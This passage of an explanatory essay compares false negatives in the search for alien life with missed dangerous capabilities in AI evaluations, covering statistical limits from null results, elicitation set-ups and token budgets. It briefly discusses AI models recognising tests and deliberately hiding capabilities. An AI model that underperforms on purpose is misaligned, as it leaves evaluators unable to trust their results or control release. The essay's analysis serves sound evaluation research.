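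In 2008, the Phoenix lander found perchlorate, a salt containing chlorine and oxygen, in soil near the Martian north pole. It made up about 0.5% of the soil, many orders of magnitude more than in typical deserts on Earth. Perchlorate does little when cold, but Cowen explained in *Science News* that it breaks down when heated to between 200 and 500°C, the range that the Viking ovens used. The fragments then attack organic compounds. If the soil Viking tested contained perchlorate, heating it to release organic matter for analysis would have destroyed most of that matter.

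Rafael Navarro-González and colleagues tested this idea in 2010. They added a little perchlorate to Chilean desert soil containing organic matter and analysed it as Viking had. NASA JPL's *Missing piece inspires new look at Mars puzzle* reports that they found chloromethane and dichloromethane, the two compounds the Viking team had dismissed. Working backwards, they estimated that the soil had contained 1.5 to 6.5 parts per million of organic carbon at the first landing site and 0.7 to 2.6 at the second. Even the lowest estimate for the first site is 100 times the concentration of chloromethane that the lander recorded there.

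The title of a news report on this work, *Viking landers did detect organics on Mars* (2011), overstates the result. Navarro-González and colleagues showed that organic matter and perchlorate together could have produced Viking's results, but not that either was in the soil at the Viking sites. Neither Viking lander could test for perchlorate, and Phoenix had landed far away. Their estimates also depend on Martian soil behaving in the oven like soil from Chile.

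Benner (2025) recounts the dispute that followed. Klaus Biemann, who had led the Viking analysis, and Jeffrey Bada published an objection in 2011, and Navarro-González and McKay replied. The Curiosity rover, which landed in 2012, soon detected chlorinated organic compounds when it heated soil in Gale Crater, but its scientists attributed them to perchlorate reacting with organic material the rover had brought from Earth. The result was awkward for both sides because it confirmed that perchlorate in real Martian soil produces such compounds, but also meant that Viking could have detected them even if Mars had no organic matter.

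Curiosity later found organic compounds that probably did come from Mars, at concentrations of many parts per million, in mudstone from an ancient lake bed. McKay and colleagues count this discovery and the discovery of perchlorate as the two big changes since Viking. Together they make it quite plausible that the soil Viking tested contained organic matter and that the lander's ovens destroyed it. They don't prove it, because 3-billion-year-old mudstone may preserve compounds that loose surface soil does not.

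None of this shows that Viking found life. The landers also carried three experiments to look for living organisms. One of them, Labeled Release, added nutrients containing radioactive carbon to the soil. The soil gave off radioactive carbon dioxide, as it would if microbes were digesting the nutrients. When the landers heated the soil to 160°C for three hours before adding the nutrients, it gave off no gas, as if the heat had killed the microbes. A major objection to this interpretation was that the soil seemed to lack organic matter, which organisms are made of. Perchlorate weakens that objection, and Benner is among the scientists who now argue that Viking did detect life.

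But perchlorate can also explain the gas without life. *Did the Viking missions discover life on Mars 50 years ago?* notes that the salt is not a strong enough oxidant to have released the gas directly. McKay and colleagues propose that cosmic rays gradually turn some of the perchlorate into hypochlorite, the active ingredient in household bleach, which reacts with the nutrients. In the laboratory, hypochlorite reproduced the timing of the release and the effect of strong heating.

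Laboratory experiments have still not reproduced one result. Soil that the lander had stored in the dark for 141 Martian days, at 10 to 26°C, no longer released any gas. Gilbert Levin, who led the experiment, saw this as a sign that organisms had died. McKay and colleagues think an unstable chemical decayed, which is reasonable, but nobody has demonstrated it. They consider the chemical explanation much stronger overall, but stress that it does not rule out life on Mars. The discovery of perchlorate reopened the question of whether the soil contained organic matter, but did little to settle whether there was life.

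Viking also shows how a positive control can mislead. If the engineers had tested the oven on ordinary desert soil from Earth, it would have passed by detecting the organic matter, because that soil contains hardly any perchlorate. The oven could detect a few parts per billion of organic matter, but only in soil without the perchlorate present on Mars.

### Searches that cover too little

Even a perfect oven could have tested only the soil that the landers put into it. Viking took its samples from the surface at two sites, including some from under a rock. *Deconstructing Alien Hunting* (2023) points out that if a survey of Mars samples only the surface and finds nothing, life may still exist deep underground. The same could be said after any deeper survey, since life could always be somewhere else or in a form that the instruments don't register. If there is no limit to how well life might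 evade a search, the probability of detecting it tends to zero. As with missing oxygen, the negative result is evidence only against the kind of life that the survey could have found, such as microbes in the top few centimetres of soil.

Searches for radio signals from other civilisations have the same difficulty on a much larger scale. Scientific American's *Life as We Don't Know It* describes a 2020 study that was the most sensitive up to that time and found no candidate signals from 1,327 nearby stars. The study could have missed a transmitter that was around another star, used another frequency, was too weak to detect or was silent while astronomers were listening.

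In *How Much SETI Has Been Done?* (2018), Wright, Kanodia and Lubar calculated how much of the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) several large radio searches had completed. They treated each possible signal as a point in an eight-dimensional space, whose dimensions include the transmitter's location, frequency and strength. Together, the searches had covered about 6 parts in a billion billion of that space, similar to the volume of a large hot tub or small swimming pool compared with that of Earth's oceans.

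That fraction depends on where they set the boundaries of the space, such as the weakest transmitter worth counting. It is also not the probability that the searches would have found a signal if any existed, unless there were exactly one signal and it were equally likely to be anywhere in the space. A hot tub of seawater is too small a sample to test for whales, but it is quite a good one for plankton. Similarly, the searches provide almost no evidence about whether a few transmitters exist somewhere in the galaxy, but they are evidence against the idea that most nearby stars constantly send us powerful signals at the frequencies astronomers have checked.

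### Signs that nobody recognises

Sometimes the evidence is already in the data, but astronomers cannot tell that life produced it. Cockell gives the example of microbes that release nitrogen. Nitrogen makes up 78% of Earth's air, but Mars and Venus have it too. Earth's living things contain only about a thousandth as much nitrogen as its atmosphere. To detect such a small biological contribution on a distant planet, astronomers would need to know how much nitrogen its rocks hold and how quickly they exchange it with the air. Cockell calls this the "problem of exoplanet thermodynamic uncertainty" and stresses that a better telescope would not solve it, because the missing knowledge is about the planet's geology rather than its spectrum.

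Pigments can be just as ambiguous. *Deinococcus* bacteria are a similar red to the iron oxides that colour Mars. On a planet like Mars, an astronomer could record the colour of a vast colony and reasonably take it for rust.

Astronomers can even mistake a sign of life for a sign of its absence. Some microbes consume carbon monoxide, so a planet with a lot of it might seem lifeless. Arthur and colleagues call such an indicator an "antibiosignature", but they note that living things can also cause carbon monoxide to accumulate. Cockell describes a study that made this kind of argument about Mars. The Martian atmosphere contains carbon monoxide and hydrogen, which suggests that few organisms near the surface are consuming them. The study accepted that organisms might still be consuming the gases in particular places. The argument therefore counts against widespread life of one type, but much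 less against small or deep communities.

Failure to recognise life is only one possible cause of a false negative. *False negatives in the search for extraterrestrial life* (ten Kate, Baqué and colleagues, 2026) divides the possible causes into three groups. The first is the abundance, activity, appearance and location of the life itself. The second is the traces it leaves, which may not last or may be hard to detect. The third is the limits of the detection methods.

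The classification also lists inactivity and poor preservation as causes. Universe Today's *Alien life may be missed by current space missions* explains inactivity as life that is hibernating. An experiment like Viking's, which offers food and waits for a response, could miss dormant organisms that did not wake up in time. Poor preservation matters most in the search for past life. Mars had its wettest period more than 3 billion years ago, and anything that lived there then would be detectable now only if its remains had survived.

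The groups also overlap. Perchlorate in the Viking ovens would count as a limitation of the method, but it could equally count as a failure of detectability, since an instrument that didn't heat the organic matter might have detected it. The classification is therefore more useful as a checklist for planning a mission than for sorting past failures. It also doesn't include the probability of each cause, which is needed to calculate a search's sensitivity.

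In Utrecht University's *Missed opportunities in the search for extraterrestrial life*, ten Kate says that "we tend to look for things we already know". One of her examples is a set of iron-bearing minerals found on Mars in 2025. Their oxidation differs from that of the surrounding minerals in a way that, on Earth, only life is known to cause. She argues that if life did make these minerals and scientists move on without explaining them, the result will be a false negative. She does not claim that the minerals are evidence of life or that anyone has missed anything yet.

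Scientists usually discover false negatives of this sort only in retrospect. The Viking team's decision to dismiss the chlorine compounds was reasonable given what anyone knew about Mars in 1976, and scientists had no reason to revisit it until a different spacecraft provided one 32 years later. Ten Kate worries that in the meantime space agencies may stop funding missions to places that seem lifeless, and governments may allow mining that destroys undiscovered organisms. She and her colleagues want researchers to look for the causes of false negatives before a mission flies, by combining laboratory experiments, modelling and fieldwork on Earth.

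### What the Galileo spacecraft found on Earth

Astronomers have tested their methods on Earth, the one planet they know has life. In December 1990, NASA's Galileo spacecraft flew past Earth on its way to Jupiter, and Carl Sagan and colleagues used its instruments to search for life as if they knew nothing about the planet. *A Search for Life on Earth from the Galileo Spacecraft* (1993) reported abundant oxygen, methane far out of chemical balance with that oxygen, a surface pigment with a sharp absorption edge in red light, and radio signals that only technology seemed able to explain.

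The flyby succeeded as a positive control. It showed that signs of life exist, that they reach space and that scientists can recognise them without assuming that they come from life. If Galileo had found nothing, a negative result from a similar search elsewhere would have carried little weight.

But Galileo was very close to Earth. Schwieterman notes that it detected the red edge in data with a resolution of 1 to 2 kilometres, so it could separate forests from oceans and clouds. From another star, all of these would blend into a single point of light, and the red edge would raise Earth's near-infrared brightness by only about 2 to 10%, depending on the clouds and which side of the planet is in view. According to a study Schwieterman cites, detecting the red edge would take a signal-to-noise ratio about six times that needed to detect the main oxygen band.

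Cruder measurements could mislead astronomers. Satellites that monitor crops use an index that compares a surface's brightness in near-infrared and visible light. Plants are brighter in the near-infrared, but bare rock and soil often are too, so they can resemble plants on this index. Schwieterman reports that the Moon's value is closer than Earth's overall value to that of Earth's vegetation. An astronomer who relied on the index alone might conclude that the Moon was more likely than Earth to have plants.

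The flyby also tested Earth at only one moment in its history. A billion years ago, Earth was just as inhabited, but Galileo would have found no radio transmissions or forests, and by Reinhard and colleagues' estimates, the air would have held at most 1% of today's oxygen. Life would have been much harder to detect with a search that relies on oxygen and vegetation. A spacecraft passing so close might still have detected some ozone or a trace of methane, but the 1990 result doesn't show whether it would have.

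There is also reason to expect that any planet whose inhabitants can run this test will pass it. Cockell suggests that large, intelligent brains may need the energy that oxygen makes available. If so, astronomers can evolve only on planets that already have a detectable biosignature, and their own planet is an unusually easy test of their methods. Galileo's detection of life on Earth is therefore weak evidence of what fraction of inhabited planets a similar search would detect, even if its instruments could work just as well from light years away.

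## How many null results are needed to support a claim of absence?

One search, like Galileo's single observation of one planet, can miss its target. Astronomers can repeat the search on more planets, and evaluators can give an AI model more attempts. Repetition guards well against bad luck, but it does not correct a fault that spoils every trial in the same way.

### The upper limit from zero successes

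Suppose a model fails a task in n independent attempts, and let p be its chance of success on each one. The probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If the true success rate were above p_max, the model would have had less than a 5% chance of failing every time. Statisticians therefore call p_max the 95% upper limit. The approximation 3/n is known as the rule of three, which Kaur credits to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The limit is 9.5% after 30 failures and 1.0% after 300. It never reaches zero, so a run of failures can show at most that success is rarer than some chosen rate.

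Google's testers make between 10 and 200 attempts at each hacking challenge, so the upper limit they can put on a model's success rate could vary widely. A model that fails all 10 attempts might still succeed up to 26% of the time, while one that fails all 200 might succeed up to 1.5% of the time.

Even 1.5% may be too high if an attacker can keep trying. By definition, a model whose true rate is exactly p_max has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in another n attempts. Evaluators who see 200 failures therefore can't rule out, at 95% confidence, that an attacker would probably succeed within 200 attempts. To show with the same confidence that the attacker's chance is below 5%, they would need about 58 times as many failed attempts as the attacker will make, with no successes. Repeated attempts are less of a concern if a failure would expose the attacker or use up expensive materials.

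The limit also applies only to the kind of trial that the evaluators ran. Gemini 3 Pro failed all 13 of the simulated cyberattacks that Google's staff designed. The formula would give a limit of 21% if those 13 were a random sample of all the attacks that concern Google. They were not, so it gives no limit for attacks in general.

### What an empty survey of planets would rule out

Astronomers use the same calculation to decide how large a telescope to build. *Habitable Worlds Observatory (HWO)* (2026), a working group's report on a proposed NASA space telescope, considers a survey of about 25 rocky planets at the right distance from their stars for liquid water. If none showed signs of life, the group says, astronomers could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 10% of such planets have observable signs of life. The group's own formula gives a slightly higher limit of 11% for 25 planets,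 and reaching 10% would take 29.

In *What if we find nothing?*, Angerhausen, Balbi and colleagues (2025) set a stricter standard. They wanted an upper limit on the fraction of planets with a given feature that would be wrong only one time in a thousand. They began with "perfect" observations, in which astronomers are certain that each planet lacks the feature. About 40 of these would give a 99.9% upper limit of 0.2, and about 80 would give 0.1.

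Angerhausen and colleagues use a Bayesian method, so the answer depends on what someone believed about the rate before the survey. They tried five starting beliefs. One came from our own solar system, counting Earth as a success and Venus and Mars as failures. It treats life as fairly common, so it takes more null results to overcome. Without any starting belief, the corresponding numbers are 31 and 66 planets. They find that the choice of starting belief matters little once a survey has 20 to 50 planets.

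Smaller surveys would set much weaker limits. One design for LIFE, a proposed European-led telescope, might find only six suitable planets. The calculation for this case used the Jeffreys prior, a standard starting belief that gives extra weight to rates near 0 and near 1. Six perfect null results would then give an upper limit of 57% at 99.9% confidence, so life could still be present on more than half of such planets. A larger design with 16 planets would lower the limit to 28%. The limit also depends on the confidence level. The 25 planets that give a limit of 11% at 95% confidence give one of 24% at 99.9%, so a reader who sees only the limits might think that one survey was twice as informative as another.

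A low limit is different from a claim that there is no life at all. *The Catastrophic Consequences of Agnosticism for Life Searches and a Possible Workaround* compares the hypothesis that no planet has a biosignature produced by life with the hypothesis that some fraction f of planets do. It counts evidence as strong if the data are ten times as probable under one hypothesis as under the other. If every value of f is equally likely beforehand, nine perfect null results are strong evidence for no biosignatures. Under the Jeffreys prior it takes 32, and a survey of 25 planets falls just short, with a ratio of about 8.9.

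These numbers are surprisingly small because the hypothesis that "some" planets have biosignatures includes the possibility that most of them do, and a few null results make that very unlikely. Against the specific hypothesis that 1% of planets have biosignatures, 25 null results give a ratio of only 1.3, and a ratio of ten would take 230. So the survey would mostly provide evidence that detectable life is not common, which would give somebody who already thought it was rare little reason to change their mind.

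The same rate can also look small or large depending on how many planets there are. *Quantifying the information impact of future searches for exoplanetary biosignatures* assumes that our galaxy has about 10 billion potentially habitable planets, roughly 3,500 of them within 100 light years. If astronomers examined all 3,500 and found nothing, the rule of three would limit detectable life to fewer than one planet in a thousand, but more than 8 million planets in the galaxy could still have it. The paper starts by giving equal probability to every order of magnitude for the number of such planets, from far less than one to 100 million. Finding nothing on all 3,500 would make numbers much above a million unlikely and leave the rest of the range almost unchanged. A single detection would raise the probability of there being more than 100,000 such planets to over 95%.

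### Errors that more planets can fix

Angerhausen and colleagues model two ways in which observations can go wrong. One is that the survey includes a planet that does not belong in it. If astronomers are looking for life on rocky planets and include a small gas planet by mistake, finding nothing there is irrelevant. Angerhausen and colleagues therefore count each null result as only part of an observation. If half of the planets do not belong, 100 null results count as 50, and observing twice as many planets fully makes up for the loss.

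The other error is a null result that hides a positive, such as an inhabited planet that astronomers classify as lifeless. If this happens for a fraction U of all N planets in the survey, they add N × U hidden positives to the count. Starting from the Jeffreys prior, their belief about the true rate after N null results is then

Beta(0.5 + N × U, 0.5 + N × (1 − U))

This is the distribution someone would have after seeing N × U successes and N × (1 − U) failures. As N grows, it concentrates around U. If 20% of the null results are hidden positives, no number of planets can bring the estimate below 20%. Even a small U has a large effect. With 100 planets, a 5% rate of hidden positives gives a 99.9% limit of about 0.15, which is worse than the limit of 0.10 when half the planets do not belong in the survey.

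With a 20% rate of hidden positives, the 99.9% limit can never fall below 0.2, however many planets astronomers observe. Angerhausen and colleagues put this floor at 0.4, but their own formula gives a limit of about 0.41 for 50 planets, 0.34 for 100 and 0.24 for 1,000, and the limit tends towards 0.2 as the number of planets grows.

The floor also follows from how Angerhausen and colleagues define the error. If 20% of all the planets in a survey are inhabited planets that astronomers have missed, then at least 20% of the planets must be inhabited. The team presents this definition as the most pessimistic reading of being "80% confident" in each observation, and it is a legitimate reading of that phrase. But when astronomers test their methods, they usually measure how often they miss a planet that does have the feature. If life is rare, missed inhabited planets will be a small share of the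 survey even when the method misses most of them.

A known miss rate of this sort does not create a floor. Suppose a method detects a fraction s of inhabited planets and never gives a false alarm. If a fraction f of planets are inhabited, each observation has a probability of s × f of detecting life, and the formula for zero successes puts an upper limit on that product. The limit on f itself is

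f_max = [1 − 0.05^(1/n)] / s

With 100 null results, lowering the sensitivity from 1 to 0.8 raises the 95% upper limit only from 3.0% to 3.7%. Even at 99.9% confidence, the limit is 8.3%, compared with 34% when a fifth of all null results are false negatives. The limit for a sensitivity of 0.8 also keeps falling as astronomers add planets.

The working group makes a similar adjustment. It supposes that 10% of planets are copies of Earth, each seen at a random point in its history, and that 11% of those copies are too young to have life. That would leave 8.9% of all planets inhabited, and the number of planets needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one with life would rise from 29 to 33.

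Surveys for planets handle missed detections in much the same way. *Detecting White Dwarf Exoplanets in the Roman Era* (2026) considers the possibility that NASA's Roman telescope will find no planets crossing in front of white dwarfs, the dense remnants of stars like the Sun. Most such planets would never cross their star from our viewpoint, so the calculation replaces the number of stars with an effective survey size, N, which is roughly the number of planets the survey would detect if every star had one. The upper limit on the fraction of white dwarfs with planets is then 1 − 0.05^(1/(N + 1)). The extra 1 comes from initially treating all rates as equally likely. If N were zero, the limit would be 95%, which is what that starting assumption implies before any observations.

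In the search for life, nobody knows s. If life elsewhere followed Earth's history, the estimates in the previous section would put s between one in seven and slightly more than one in two. Finding nothing on 25 planets would then set an upper limit on the share of planets that are inhabited of between 20% and 79%, depending on s. The calculation also assumes that each inhabited planet has an independent chance of being detectable. If life stays underground almost everywhere, astronomers could survey a thousand planets and miss it on nearly all the inhabited ones for the same reason.

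### Many attempts by one AI system

A shared fault is a much more immediate worry when all the trials test one AI system. Evaluators who run 1,000 attempts on a model usually use the same prompts, tools and scoring rules throughout. If that setup prevents the capability from showing, or the model conceals it, every attempt will fail.

Let h be the probability that the whole test is blind to the capability in this way, given that the model has it. If the test is not blind, let p be the model's chance of success on each attempt. The probability that a capable model fails all n attempts is

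P(n failures | capable) = h + (1 − h)(1 − p)ⁿ

Only the last factor shrinks as n grows, so the probability never falls below h. The table shows this for p = 0.05 and h = 0.2. For comparison, it includes a test with no blindness and one in which a random fault independently ruins 20% of attempts.

| Attempts | No blindness | A fault ruins each attempt with probability 0.2 | The whole test is blind with probability 0.2 |
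|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.599 | 0.665 | 0.679 |
| 30 | 0.215 | 0.294 | 0.372 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.017 | 0.205 |
| 10,000 | about 0 | about 0 | 0.200 |

Random faults, like a known miss rate in a survey, slow the evaluators down, but more attempts make up for them. After ten attempts, a test that may be blind looks almost the same as one with random faults. After 100, the test that may be blind is 12 times as likely to have missed a capable model, and another 9,900 attempts barely reduce its chance of missing one.

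If a model without the capability always fails, these probabilities are also the likelihood ratios of the negative result. Evaluators who began with a 30% probability that the model has the capability should lower it to 8.1% after 100 failures, and to 7.9% after unlimited failures. That is low enough for a developer with a 10% limit for release, but not for one with a 5% limit. The 5% limit requires a sensitivity of 0.88, and with h at 0.2, no number of attempts can raise the sensitivity above 0.8.

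If a model has the capability but fails 100 times, there is a 98% probability that the test was blind to it and a 2% probability that the model failed every time by chance. Evaluators should then improve the test instead of repeating it. Reducing h, the prior probability that the test is blind, from 0.2 to 0.1 would cut the likelihood ratio roughly in half, from 0.205 to 0.105.

A second, different test can also help. If each of two tests independently has a 0.2 chance of being blind, the floor falls to 0.04 and the evaluators' 30% can fall to 1.7%. If the tests are blind for the same reason, the second adds nothing. Kaur makes this point about a model that works out that it is being tested and adopts a single strategy for every test. All the results then depend on that strategy, so together they can't reveal more about the model than the strategy allows.

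The formula requires a value for h. Evaluators can't get this value from the failures themselves, so they have to estimate it from outside the run, for instance with a positive control.

### When a clean sheet is strong evidence

Kaur sets blindness aside and asks how much a test with no harmful outputs can show when the attempts are independent. The answer depends mainly on how rare the harmful output would be. The table shows Kaur's results for four possible rates. The last column compares each rate with half that rate, because developers often claim to have made a model safer by about that much.

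| Rate of harmful output | Chance of a clean sheet on 520 prompts | Prompts needed to bring that chance below 5% | Prompts needed for a likelihood ratio of 0.1 against half the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 29,956 | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 299,572 | 460,514 |

If a model gave harmful answers to 1 in 100 prompts, it would be very unlikely to get through 520 prompts without giving one, so a test with no harmful answers is strong evidence that the rate is lower. If the rate were 1 in 10,000, the same result would be almost certain, so it barely helps evaluators distinguish that rate from zero. The 95% upper limit from 520 harmless answers is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. A developer can truthfully report that limit, but it provides little reassurance about a type of harm that would be catastrophic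 even once in 10,000 prompts.

Seven of the eight test sets that Kaur reviewed have at least 299 prompts, and the largest has 2,100. These sets can rule out common failures but are far too small to rule out rare ones. Kaur assumes that no one could feasibly run more than 100,000 prompts. For any failure rate below about 1 in 70,000, finding no failures in 100,000 prompts would not even halve the odds of that rate relative to a rate half as large.

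Kaur imagines a regulator who considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one, and who initially thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. That regulator needs a likelihood ratio of 0.01. If "unsafe" means a rate of 1 in 100 and "safe" means half that, 915 clean answers are enough. The regulator needs 92,097 if the unsafe rate is 1 in 10,000 and the safe rate is again half that.

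Kaur also argues that finding no harmful outputs can be stronger evidence than observing a failure. Kaur's example uses 520 prompts to choose between harmful-output rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 200. The likelihood ratio of the higher rate to the lower is 0.07 if there are no harmful outputs and 0.15 if there is one. The arithmetic is right, but both results favour the lower rate, because a rate of 1 in 100 should have produced about five harmful outputs. The example therefore doesn't show a null result outweighing evidence for a higher rate.

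All these numbers are valid only if the attempts are independent. Test designers often write many prompts from the same template, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each group and ρ is the correlation between answers within a group. With 25 prompts per group and a correlation of only 0.1, 520 prompts are equivalent to about 153 independent ones, and the limit rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%.

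Evaluators can also overcount trials when an expert chooses each message based on the model's last reply. An expert who sends 100 messages this way has run one trial rather than 100. A second trial would mean starting again with a different expert who knows nothing of the first attempt. Even one such trial may be strong evidence. If the expert would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and only 10% of safe ones, a single failed trial is as informative as about 4,400 clean answers would be for distinguishing a rate of 1 in 1,000 from a rate of 1 in 2,000. Making each attempt more likely to expose the capability usually takes less effort than adding attempts.

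The test prompts must also resemble the prompts that the claim covers. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 messages from real users. The test prompts were about three times as similar to one another as they were to the real messages. Evaluators would therefore need a separate argument to apply the 0.57% limit from the test prompts to ordinary use. The comparison doesn't show that the tests are unrealistic as attacks, since few ordinary users are attackers.

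Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's 2026 ICML paper, *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, turns the calculation into a formal test. Evaluators first choose a threshold, such as success on 1% of attempts. They may claim the capability is absent only if a model at or above that threshold would be very unlikely to produce the results they observed. This gives "absent" a definite meaning, which others can dispute by arguing for a different threshold.

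Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied this test to published data and found that several widely cited negative findings were based on too few attempts to support the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. For instance, 30 failures in 30 attempts can't support a claim that a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, because a model that succeeds 5% of the time would fail all 30 attempts more than a fifth of the time.

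Evaluators can run fewer attempts by checking the results as they come in and stopping once the evidence is strong enough. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi calculate that this reduces the average number of attempts by up to 40% when the capability is absent. Testing for several capabilities requires more attempts for each one, because every test is another chance to declare a capability absent by mistake. Under the simplest correction, evaluators who test for ten capabilities and want at most a 5% chance of any such mistake must limit the chance to 0.5% per test. For a threshold of 1%, that raises the number of failures needed per capability from 299 to 528.

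### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Evaluators can run an AI model thousands of times, but to find out whether it helps people do something dangerous, they have to recruit people, and each person is one expensive trial. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report the largest public experiment of this type. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to complete tasks that stand in for hazardous work with viruses. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests.

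Four of the 77 people with AI completed the main series of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters, but also with a worrying increase from about 7% to about 17%.

The researchers had expected about 19% of participants to succeed without AI and 40% with it. Roughly 75 people in each group would have given them a 90% chance of detecting that difference. But the tasks were far harder than they expected, and with so few successes, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. If a significant benefit counts as a detection, the likelihood ratio of finding none is about 0.67 for a doubling and 0.28 for a tripling. The trial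 is therefore modest evidence against a large effect and weak evidence against a moderate one, much like the underpowered medical trials that Altman and Bland criticized.

Less strict measures gave some evidence that AI helped. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks and higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. After the trial, the researchers combined the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes no effect, and choosing an analysis after seeing the results makes it easier to find a pattern by accident. But the combined estimate is more sensitive than a count of the nine people who finished. Hong and colleagues conclude that AI models from mid-2025 did not "substantially increase" novices' completion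 of complex procedures. The main result alone can't support this conclusion, since its interval includes a rise of more than 150%.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) used a different proxy, biology problems that novices could solve at a computer, and found a very different result. Access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a 2.6- to 6.9-fold increase in their odds of success (95% confidence interval). Both findings can be true, because AI may help novices answer questions much more than it helps them carry out the work by hand, as Hong and colleagues suggest. But an evaluator who had run only one of these studies might have concluded that AI gives novices little help with biology, or a lot, depending on which study it was.

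Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. Many participants made limited use of the models, and 40% of those with AI never gave a model an image of their work. People more skilled at using AI might have got more from it. The models have also changed since the trial. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the participants' conversations and found that the mid-2025 models made several consequential mistakes that 2026 models do not make. The older models were also much worse at handling poorly written questions. Some of the failures in the trial may therefore have come from bad advice rather than from the difficulty of learning laboratory skills from text, and a new trial could find a larger effect. Recruiting 1,000 more novices to use the 2025 models would have narrowed the confidence interval, but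 it would not have measured how much the 2026 models can help.

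## How can an AI system have a capability that its evaluation does not show?

An AI evaluation can miss a capability at any step of the detection chain, but some steps fail much more often than others. Evaluators quite often give a model too few tools or too little computing power, choose tasks that don't require the relevant skill, or score attempts wrongly. New models often recognise when they are being tested, but there is much weaker evidence that this recognition makes them appear less capable. Most cases of a model deliberately hiding a capability come from experiments designed to produce them.

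### Too few tools and too little computing

In a capture-the-flag challenge, a hacker has to find a piece of text, the flag, hidden in a practice system. InterCode-CTF is a set of 100 such challenges at high-school level. In March 2024, Google DeepMind reported that its Gemini 1.0 model had solved 24 of the 81 it tried, which suggested that the model was a poor hacker. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) showed how much such a result can depend on the set-up. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 85 of the challenges. In the benchmark's original set-up, the model solved 26 with one attempt at each and 43 with ten. After they spent a few weeks improving the set-up, the same model solved 79 with five attempts.

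The original set-up allowed ten commands per challenge, showed the model only the last five and cut off each result after 500 characters. In the logs, the model often found the flag but had no commands left to submit it. Turtayev and colleagues changed the set-up without teaching the model anything about hacking. They allowed 30 turns, let the model see its whole history and installed programs that it had tried to use and found missing. They also had it write down its reasoning before each command and stop to make a plan.

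Memory alone can't easily explain why GPT-4o did so much better in the second set-up. Some of the flags may have been in its training data, but the model had the same training in both set-ups. Turtayev and colleagues did not rerun Gemini 1.0, so it is unclear how many of its 57 failures were due to the set-up rather than the model.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, cite an even larger jump. GPT-4 Turbo succeeded on 5% of the tasks in a test of whether it could exploit a common type of memory error. When other researchers gave the model better supporting software, it succeeded on 71% of the tasks with one attempt and on all of them with several. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can establish the least a model can do but never the most, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether they have found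 the best set-up.

Since late 2025, the computing budget has become a bigger problem, at least in hacking tests. Evaluators measure it in tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked progress in hacking with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task, which AISI says understates what the best models can do. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, recent models can make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budgets, and about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that, with 2.5 million tokens per task, one recent model could reliably complete hacking tasks that take a skilled person about 40 minutes, and with 50 million it could complete tasks that take about 4 hours.

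A small token budget makes models fail the hardest tasks first, because the number of tokens a model needs grows roughly in proportion to the time a person would need. One of AISI's simulated attacks, called The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. With a limit of 10 million, every model would have failed, and the evaluators would not have learned which ones could complete it with more tokens.

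The token budget also affects how strongly repeated failures suggest that a model lacks a capability. AISI describes a model that might succeed on 5% of attempts with 2 million tokens and on 30% with 50 million. Such a model would fail ten times in a row 60% of the time with the smaller budget, but only 3% of the time with the larger one. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost only about $10 each on average, although a full evaluation needs many of them.

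More computing helps much more on some tasks than on others. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised the token budget well above the usual level on several benchmarks in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. This added about 12 percentage points on expert-level mathematics and on a broad exam of expert knowledge, but only 0.3 points on one set of software tasks, where the usual budget was already large, and almost nothing on medical questions. Feedback also affected the gain on the exam. Models gained about 15 points from the extra tokens when they learned whether each answer was correct, and about 8 when they did not. Attackers often get this kind of feedback, because they can see whether a break-in has worked.

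A model that often runs out of tokens may not do better with more of them. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that reached its token limit in about 81% of its failed attempts at a set of hacking tasks. Simulated increases in the limit barely improved its success rate, so it was probably using the tokens without getting closer to a solution.

Evaluators can learn more from how results change with the token budget than from a single score. If the success rate is still rising at the largest budget tested, the score is only a lower bound. McFadyen and colleagues found that success rates were still rising at 50 million tokens for all ten models they examined on a set of 71 hacking tasks. If the success rate has levelled off, more tokens would probably not have helped, though a missing tool still might. Barnett and Thiergart are right that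 evaluators can't prove they have found a model's limit, but evaluators can check whether a common obstacle, too small a token budget, is still holding the model back.

The closest counterpart in the search for life is a dormant organism that did not wake up in time to respond to Viking's nutrients.

### Refusals and filters

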